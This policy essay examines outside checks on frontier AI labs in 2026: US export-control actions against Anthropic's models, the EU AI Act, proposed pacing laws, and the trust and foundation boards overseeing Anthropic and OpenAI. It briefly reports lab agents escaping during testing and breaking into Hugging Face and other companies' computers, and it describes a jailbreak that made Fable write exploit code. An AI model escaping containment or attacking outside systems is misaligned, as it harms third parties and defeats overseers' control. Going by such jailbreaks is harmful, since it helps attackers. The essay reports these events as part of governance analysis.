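On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. There is no sign that it held another public exercise first. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company will keep improving the text as it learns from research, use and feedback, but mentions no survey or panel. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was asking people where they disagreed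 with the balance it had struck. By then it had already published the new version. Earlier surveys and feedback forms may still have influenced it.

Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. But the public might have had opinions on some of the changes. OpenAI removed a section that told the model to love humanity, and moved the rule on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the second change may make little practical difference. But it came three months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and people outside the company might have liked to discuss it beforehand.

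### Does this give the public influence?

The participants had about as much formal power over OpenAI as METR has over Anthropic, since OpenAI did not have to act on their opinions. OpenAI did publish some reasons for refusing changes, which is more than Anthropic has promised METR. But OpenAI did so voluntarily, and it has not committed to consulting the public before each revision.

Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues that AI governance must be representative, transparent and accountable. Altman has said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, and Austin objects that nobody elected him to make that choice. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a body to coordinate safety testing and incident reports,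 but Austin considers it no more democratic, because the labs fund it and no public regulator supervises it.

One objection to public bodies is that ordinary people don't know enough about how models work. This is true of many technical questions, but the rules also involve value judgments, and people harmed by a model may notice problems that its developers miss. Anthropic's experience with disability is a modest example. Experts also have less of an advantage than one might expect. In November, *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance on writing model specs. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes that the public set the goals and experts write the rules that serve them. The experts would still have a lot of discretion, but the public could judge their rules against a stated goal.

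Both companies' samples were small. A random sample of a thousand people can measure opinion in one country with a margin of error of about three percentage points, but neither company's sample was truly random. OpenAI also spread its participants across 19 countries, which left an average of fewer than 40 people per country outside the United States, too few to measure national opinion reliably.

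I find the company's control over the questions harder to excuse.

 

A larger sample would not solve this problem, because both exercises asked only how a chatbot should answer, not whether the company should train or release a more capable one. Yet in another poll that Austin cites, 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place.

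### What a binding version would require

Suppose OpenAI gave a public panel the final decision on one part of the Model Spec, such as the rules on political content. An independent organiser would choose perhaps 200 people by lottery, pay them, and give them several weekends to hear from campaigners, researchers and OpenAI staff. The panel would need to hear about effects on whole elections as well as single conversations, or it might repeat the mistake OpenAI worried about in 2025. The organiser would set the agenda, and panel members could add to it.

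OpenAI would have to commit to following the panel's decisions before it knew what they were. The agreement would specify which sections the panel controls, what majority it needs, and when the company may depart from a decision, for instance to obey the law or stop an urgent danger. The panel would also approve the final wording, since a small change by the drafters could alter what the panel had decided.

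Even then, OpenAI could adopt a sentence and do little to train its models to follow it. An outside evaluator would therefore need to test the models before and after the change, and have enough read access to see how OpenAI used the sentence in training. If the models did not follow it, OpenAI would have to correct the training by a fixed date or return to the panel with an explanation.

Finally, somebody outside the company would need the power to enforce the agreement, for example through a contract that lets an independent body sue. The panel's funding should be committed in advance, so that OpenAI could not close the panel after an unwelcome decision. The panel would then control a few pages of the Model Spec, but it would have no say over when OpenAI released the next model.

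## Government power to delay or block releases and training

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models that were already on sale, and persuaded OpenAI to hold a third back from the public. No evaluator has had this much effect on a lab's releases. Congress had passed no law on releasing AI models, and President Trump had just signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. Conner (2026) nevertheless called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Whether that is right depends largely on what would have happened if either company had refused.

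### The voluntary framework of June 2

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company kept it from wide release. Trump responded on June 2 with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models.

Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other officials, using a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early.

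Under the order, these 30 days come before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. News reports often describe the 30 days as coming before public release. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14.

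Trump's order relies on the president's general authority and names no statute that would let the government stop a release. It also rules out using its section on frontier models to create a mandatory licence or permit. Just Security, an online law journal, pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute, and expected the courts to block any attempt.

A company can ignore an invitation to join, but a developer that joined and then disagreed with the NSA's classification would have no remedy under the order, which creates no rights enforceable in court. The developer might not even learn the NSA's reasons for its decision, because the tests are classified and the government shares its assessments only "as appropriate".

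### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of organisations defending their software. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release.

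Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

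This was formally a licence requirement for foreigners, but in practice it was a veto. It also affected Anthropic's own foreign researchers, who lost access to models they might have needed to fix the problem.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. With it, Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

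*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He considered the jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow, that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It warned that applying the same standard to every lab would stop nearly all new releases.

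Anthropic later tested this claim, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but the government has not published evidence against it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's own testing body. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong, which would mean the department shut down a product whose safeguards its own experts rated highly.

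Many people suspected that the June order was retaliation. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking ability. This doesn't prove retaliation, and Amazon's report may have genuinely alarmed officials. But the government had published neither a standard nor its evidence, so outsiders could not tell whether it had acted out of caution or to punish the company.

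### Was it an export?

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately that it needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown called the extension of export controls to AI models and to access to them unprecedented.

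The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the two rules Lutnick cited are a poor basis for the letter. One concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Even if Fable is such a technology, the government still has to show that letting somebody use it amounts to exporting it.

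Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The rule would probably cover a foreign employee who handles a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. But a customer who types a question sees only the answer, not the weights or source code. The Commerce Department has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has written that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release.

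The government could reply that access alone lets a rival copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means sending the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this. The *Review* answers with an analogy to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can laboriously work out the source code from it. The possibility of extracting something valuable has therefore not been enough for the rule to apply in the past.

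Rozenshtein is more willing to accept the government's position. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. That could justify controls on particular answers, but to ban all foreign access, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if existing law already covered such access. The government's case for the full ban was probably weak, but no court ruled on it.

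Anthropic could have appealed within the department under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, which lets people appeal export control decisions that directly and adversely affect them. The appeal would have gone to Kessler, whose superior had signed the letter, and the ban would normally have stayed in force during the appeal. The 2018 act also excludes most of the usual grounds for challenging an agency in court, so a company would have to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

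One customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Congress also failed to get an explanation from the department before the dispute ended. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick to provide by June 26 the evidence, the criteria for lifting the ban and the name of whoever would decide. At the July hearing, Kessler said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

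### How the models came back

The ban on Fable lasted less than three weeks. On June 26, after daily talks, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. He explained that Anthropic had "committed to work with the US government on protocols and standards and releases", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

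By then, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier for the product, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and passes the request to an older model. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding than before.

Anthropic also made longer-term promises to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to have its staff help officials test them. Anthropic will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and set aside computing power for its research. Commerce got a change in under three weeks, though Anthropic considered the flaw it corrected minor. By contrast, METR had been reviewing Anthropic's reports for a year without any public sign that a review had changed a model.

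The government can also restrict Mythos again. In the June 26 letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

### GPT-5.6: a request backed by an example

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on the day of that letter. Instead, it released the models to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) attributes this to a request from the administration. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology had reportedly raised concerns. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), officials wanted to approve customers one by one and hoped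 intelligence agencies would spot threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the models.

OpenAI's own rules did not require the delay. The company had judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the models, fell below its "Critical" threshold for hacking. Sol had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not produced a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI wrote that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept useful tools from customers and from people defending computer systems. Altman called the limited launch "bad news". The administration cleared a broad release on July 8, twelve days after the planned date. Altman later spoke of "many changes" during the talks, but the limited launch is the only one publicly known.

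The government cited no legal power, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. OpenAI could formally have gone ahead, but it had just seen the Commerce Department shut down a competitor's best models in an afternoon. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

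A lab that hears this will treat the next request as close to a temporary veto. Still, because OpenAI received a request rather than an order, it kept some room to bargain and faced no penalties for launching. But a company can appeal an order and a judge can read its text, whereas a request gives a court almost nothing to review. A company that has agreed to a request can also hardly complain later that the government forced it. An administration may therefore face fewer constraints when it asks than when it orders.

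The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but refused to publish it. In October, Conner, who works for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wrote that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped labs from sharing models with foreign governments. In the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Conner imagined the administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but under a secret framework the public might never find out.

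Conner accepts that another administration might legitimately have restricted Mythos, and thinks Congress may need to give presidents a temporary power to impose such restrictions. Conner thinks that power should come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a right for Congress to override the decision. Anthropic's position is similar. Even on the night it switched off its models, the company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

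### What the European Commission can do

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU, with stricter ones for the most capable models. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents from a provider and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to the source code. It can then ask the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

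The Act uses the word "request" for these measures, but a provider that refuses one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threat of a fine makes this a formal power, unlike the request OpenAI received in June. The provider also has better protection, because the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its answer before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

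The Commission doesn't approve models before they go on sale, so it can't delay a launch simply by withholding approval. It can, however, force a model off the European market. A careful investigation takes time, and a model that is dangerous at launch could do a lot of harm before the Commission finished. Lutnick's letter worked within hours, but with almost none of the safeguards in the European procedure.

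It is less clear how far the Act covers what happens inside a lab. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a provider puts a model on the market. Some lawyers argue that this puts the summer's break-ins beyond the Commission's reach, because the agents escaped during testing. The argument looks strongest for a model like OpenAI's Internal Model 1, which the company never meant to release.

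There are at least two replies. The weaker one is that the exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the agents did attack real companies' computers. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an escape. The stronger reply is that companies selling the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks that may arise from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. A company that sells one such model in Europe might therefore have to explain how it contains that model during further tests, even if an unreleased research model falls outside the Act. If the test involved a model already on sale, the exclusion for testing before sale would not apply.

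The Commission may soon have to say how it reads the exclusion. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that it planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Opening an investigation would not stop a training run or a release, but it would probably force the Commission to state its reading, which the companies could then challenge in court.

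### Amodei's outline for a law

A power to delay or block releases could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because it happened during testing. In June, shortly before Lutnick's letter, Amodei called for a power to block the deployment of models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. In November, he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the law also cover development inside the lab.

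Under the outline's five principles, labs would have to assess their models' risks, as some state laws already require, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would limit how fast AI could take over the work of improving itself, and would slow progress in the most capable models. The government could block risky training, and a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. But Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

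The proposed power over training would give evaluators' findings more force than they have now, because an agency could act on them. The agency would need the evaluators, since a training run has no launch date that outsiders can watch for.

The wait would end by itself, but its effect would grow as AI research sped up. For example, a lab might use each generation of AI to help build a much stronger one, and start that work only once the wait is over.

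| Time to build one generation | Generations a year with no wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six, however fast the AI worked. The limit would matter most in the situation Amodei fears, where each model arrives before anyone has had time to examine the last one.

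A lab could keep working with its older models during the wait, which would weaken the effect. It could also split one large improvement into several small ones, none of which counted as "much stronger". Setting the threshold would be hard, because even METR, with private data, could not measure Anthropic's recent acceleration precisely. The lab would also need to keep the new model away from its own engineers, who already use AI for much of their work. Only someone with access to the lab's internal systems could check that it had done so.

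IFP, an innovation policy think tank, has proposed a more conditional form of pacing. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research were likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a lab crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research or to serving customers. The public might lose less than under a fixed wait, since the chips would stay in use. But incentives may not restrain a lab that expects automated research to put it far ahead of its competitors.

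### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that Sacks, who now advises Trump, had dismissed Amodei's outline as "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, usually at the expense of smaller competitors or the public. Anthropic can afford auditors, evaluators and a 90-day wait, but a new company might run out of money before finishing its first risk assessment.

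Anthropic's conduct gives the charge some support. After the June dispute, it began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and it has offered the government evaluations and tools to apply across the industry. Officials may need this help because much of the expertise is inside the labs, but a company that helps write a test will probably find it easier to pass. Altman backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, but that doesn't settle the matter, since established companies often agree on rules that suit all of them.

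The charge fits the proposed 90-day wait less well. A limit on using much stronger models to build their successors would apply first to the labs that have such models, including Anthropic, and their competitors could use the 90 days to catch up. A start-up with a weaker model would not have to wait, and lawmakers could exempt it from the audits too. One of IFP's criteria for good policy is that it not put more cautious companies at a disadvantage, as a voluntary slowdown by one lab does. A rule for every leading lab would meet that criterion.

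Sacks also has to explain why the current arrangement is better. He defended the June letter, so he evidently accepts that the government may sometimes force a model off the market. Without a statute, the choice of target depends on whoever is in office, and companies have a strong incentive to seek favour in private. In June, Amodei asked that any blocking power include protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". War on the Rocks, a national security publication, carried a similar argument for a process better insulated from politics. That process would apply to every developer whose model raised comparable questions, and officials would not simply take Anthropic's word that it had fixed a problem.

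Regulatory capture remains a danger in technical decisions, such as setting the threshold for a "much stronger" model and choosing the tests. Congress could reduce it by giving those decisions to CAISI and paying for enough experts there to make them without borrowing the labs' staff. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI.

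## Trusts, foundations and board committees: power over leaders and releases

Outsiders can also gain power within a company if its charter lets them choose the directors. An independent trust elects most of Anthropic's board, and a nonprofit foundation elects all of OpenAI's.

A board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, sets executives' pay, approves the budget and can overrule management on almost anything. Suppose a trust has chosen four of a company's seven directors, and its trustees think a new model needs two more months of testing. The trustees can tell the directors this, and if the four agree, they can outvote the other three and postpone the release. Those four can also refuse to fund a training run, or replace a chief executive who ignores them. An executive who expects to lose such a vote will often compromise before it is called.

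This influence has to pass through several people, though. Trustees can't tell a director how to vote, because directors must use their own judgment. The directors also have to hear about a release in time to stop it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, has said the board learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from Twitter.

Directors and trustees hold a legal office, whereas an evaluator has a contract. METR, for example, works at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to let it in. A director has a legal right to inspect the company's books and records, and the chief executive cannot dismiss a director. Directors who neglect their duties can be taken to court. They owe their loyalty to the company, which makes them less independent of it than METR is. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so their directors need not maximise profit and must weigh stockholders' financial interests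 against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Trustees are further removed from the company's decisions, because they choose directors but have no vote on the board.

### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, hoping it would make directors accountable to the public and give them a reason to put the public's interests first. Anthropic explained that its status as a public benefit corporation did neither, though it allowed directors to consider those interests.

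The company went public on November 19, 2026. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies file before selling shares to the public, it described its structure as novel. There are five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
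| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |

The founders' 50.1% of the vote applies to matters that stockholders decide together, including the election of the other three directors, but it doesn't let the founders choose or remove the Trust's four. Issuing more stock can't dilute it. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders lose this voting share once fewer than three of the seven have been left in the holding company for 90 days in a row. After that, according to KSL's *Who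 controls powerful AI?*, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, so a new majority of ordinary stockholders would need several years to replace all the directors it elects.

The Trust has seats for five trustees, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Sitting trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). Terms last a year and trustees can renew them indefinitely, so the others could presumably remove a colleague by not renewing the term. There were four trustees when Anthropic filed its S-1: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them made their career in AI safety.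 Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), considered the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, says in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that this could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Because the Trust controls the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuses it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to give one of its founders, its president Daniela Amodei, a seat on the committee. The committee receives notice of new trustees before the existing trustees vote on them, which gives her a chance to object but not a veto.

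The Trust's right to elect four directors also gives it a majority only when all four seats are filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists the board as it stood in early October. The Trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, but its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei, elected by common stockholders, and Yasmin Razavi, apparently elected by earlier investors. For more than four months, then, the Trust's directors held only three of the six filled seats, and under the charter then in force the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The Trust caused this itself by leaving the seat empty, although under the new charter one of its four seats also needs additional approval.

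### Who can change the Trust, and who can defend it

Anthropic described the Trust as an experiment when announcing it, and included a failsafe that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. For three years outsiders didn't know how large the supermajority had to be, because the trust agreement was secret. Anthropic published the agreement with the October filing, from which Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. This may be one reason for the employees' special class of stock. Frazier told Stokel-Walker he had seen no explicit requirement that executives defer to the board on releases. Stokel-Walker found that changing the structure itself takes substantial agreement among several parties.

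A failsafe is sensible in an untested arrangement, because somebody should be able to replace five trustees who become corrupt or stop doing their job. However, the people who can overrule the Trust work for the company, and most of them own stock in it or hope to. They may therefore find it hard to tell a bad trustee from a good one whose decision cost them money.

Few outsiders could defend the Trust in court. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, found that outside stockholders can enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. At the valuation analysts expected, about $1.5 trillion, a 10% stake would cost about $75 billion even if only half the stock counted. The trustees with voting rights, the company and the founders' holding company can also enforce the agreement.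 The trustees would probably have to sue on their own behalf, since the company and its founders are their most likely opponents.

### Can the Trust stop a training run or a release?

Anthropic's Trust can't block decisions directly in most cases. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. They can advise, and elect and remove directors. If they objected to a training run, they would have to persuade their directors to raise it at the board, or replace those directors with people who would. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article in German published four days before the filing, described the Trust as able to block important decisions under undisclosed terms.

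The earlier charter required Anthropic to warn the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. The trustees would have had time to ask their directors to stop them. Anthropic has made no similar public promise to give notice before it starts a large training run.

The exception is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Normally the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether to go ahead. But suppose Anthropic has a model that could help someone attack a power grid, and its main argument for release is that competitors' models can already do the same. Sharma notes that if the case for proceeding relies heavily on this kind of argument, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report. The Trust could then veto the release by refusing to approve it.

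The veto is narrow, but it covers an important case: a lab in a race will often be tempted to argue that its competitors are just as dangerous, and the policy makes that harder. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide whether a report relies "heavily" on that argument. If management decides, the decision falls to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, both co-founders with a say over the Class F share. Anthropic also wrote the policy voluntarily and could presumably change it. Sharma asks who ensures that the company gets the required approvals before going ahead, and Anthropic has not explained this publicly.

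A committee of the board also helps oversee model safety and security. Its members in October were Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust had elected both. If METR reported in a memo that Anthropic had crossed one of its own safety thresholds, these two directors could support the memo with their votes and ask management for an answer, which METR has no right to demand.

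### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the board's six members voted against Altman, and the other two were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Four days later, OpenAI announced that Altman would return.

In between, nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in the company, offered to hire them. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed the letter. The table shows the positions of the main parties.

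| Party | What it could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| The directors who dismissed Altman | Choose a new chief executive and stay on the board | Make employees stay |
| Altman | Negotiate, or start again elsewhere | Reinstate himself |
| Employees | Resign together | Remove a director |
| Microsoft and other investors | Hire the staff and withhold new money | Vote on the directors or chief executive |

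None of Altman's supporters had the legal power to reverse the decision. The directors could have held out, but the nonprofit might then have controlled a company with hardly any staff, while its former employees built the same technology at Microsoft. Most of the directors who had removed Altman left the board as part of the settlement. As concessions, Altman returned without a board seat and accepted an independent investigation, but he regained the seat the following March.

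The case is strong evidence that a board can't keep a chief executive out when staff and investors are united behind him, but weaker evidence about a board's power over releases. The independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not obliged them to dismiss him. The directors told the staff almost nothing about their reasons, and employees were about to sell shares at a high price. A board that postponed one model for two months and published an evaluator's evidence that the model was dangerous would be asking employees to accept much less and giving them a much better explanation. Some employees would still object, but probably not nearly all of them.

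Founders and employees defeated OpenAI's board, but the staff had no vote and had to threaten to resign. If Mowshowitz is right about the filing, the same groups at Anthropic could overrule the Trust by voting. However, OpenAI's investors could argue that the board was destroying a company they had paid for, whereas people who buy Anthropic's stock now know that the Trust exists and that they can't outvote the founders.

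Business partners would also have some influence in a dispute. After the offering, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google held 13.4%. Those shares had no votes on general matters, but both companies also supply Anthropic with computing power. Zinner points out that contracts with suppliers determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay the rent. He adds that this isn't evidence that any supplier has used such rights to pressure the company.

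Sharma suggests that boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. For a rough estimate using Anthropic's figures, about $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after September 30, or roughly $17 billion every 90 days. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at about the same amount, $16.8 billion. But Anthropic could afford to wait, because a delayed release would not stop sales of existing models and it expected to keep about $117 billion from its stock sales. The directors would find it harder to explain to stockholders and staff why a competitor had taken their customers during the delay.

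### What the attorneys general required of OpenAI

OpenAI began as a charity, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities in their states. When it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, it needed both of them not to object. They used this to obtain conditions, which OpenAI accepted in October 2025:

- The OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, although it owns only about 26% of the company.
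- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds.
- The committee's chair can observe the company's board but can't be one of its directors.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors had to be people who did not sit on the company's board.

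The second condition is stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation, which lets directors balance safety against profit. A director who voted to release a dangerous model because the company needed the revenue would breach the condition. The breach would be hard to prove, since the director could give almost any other reason for the vote.

OpenAI set up the committee in 2024, before these conditions existed, at first with Altman as a member. Later that year it made the committee independent of management and gave it the power to delay releases. The agreement with the attorneys general stops OpenAI from quietly taking that power away, and either attorney general could presumably go to court if OpenAI broke it. But neither can reject an unsuitable chief executive, as bank regulators in some countries can reject a senior banker. No attorney general had the same leverage over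 Anthropic, because it was never a charity.

Committee approval is apparently not a normal step in releasing a model at OpenAI. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Altman or a designated person then decides whether the model is safe enough. The committee can intervene, but the release goes ahead if it does nothing, so it needs to know about releases in advance and be confident enough to act. Anthropic's rule for certain Risk Reports instead requires the company to wait for approval.

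The committee's explicit power is to halt releases, so it would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during tests. The committee could have demanded safer tests, but only if it had known about the problem. The unredacted findings it will get from Transluce should help a little. Even an evaluator with no authority can be quite useful if it gives the committee information it would otherwise lack.

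Most members of the Foundation's board also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the conditions were stronger than earlier proposals but that, for people in both roles, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". At least two members, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, now serve only on the Foundation's board. Kolter chairs the committee. Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust, joined in September 2026, a month before the one-year deadline, and can observe the company's board but not vote on it. Both can question the other Foundation directors but don't have enough votes to overrule them.

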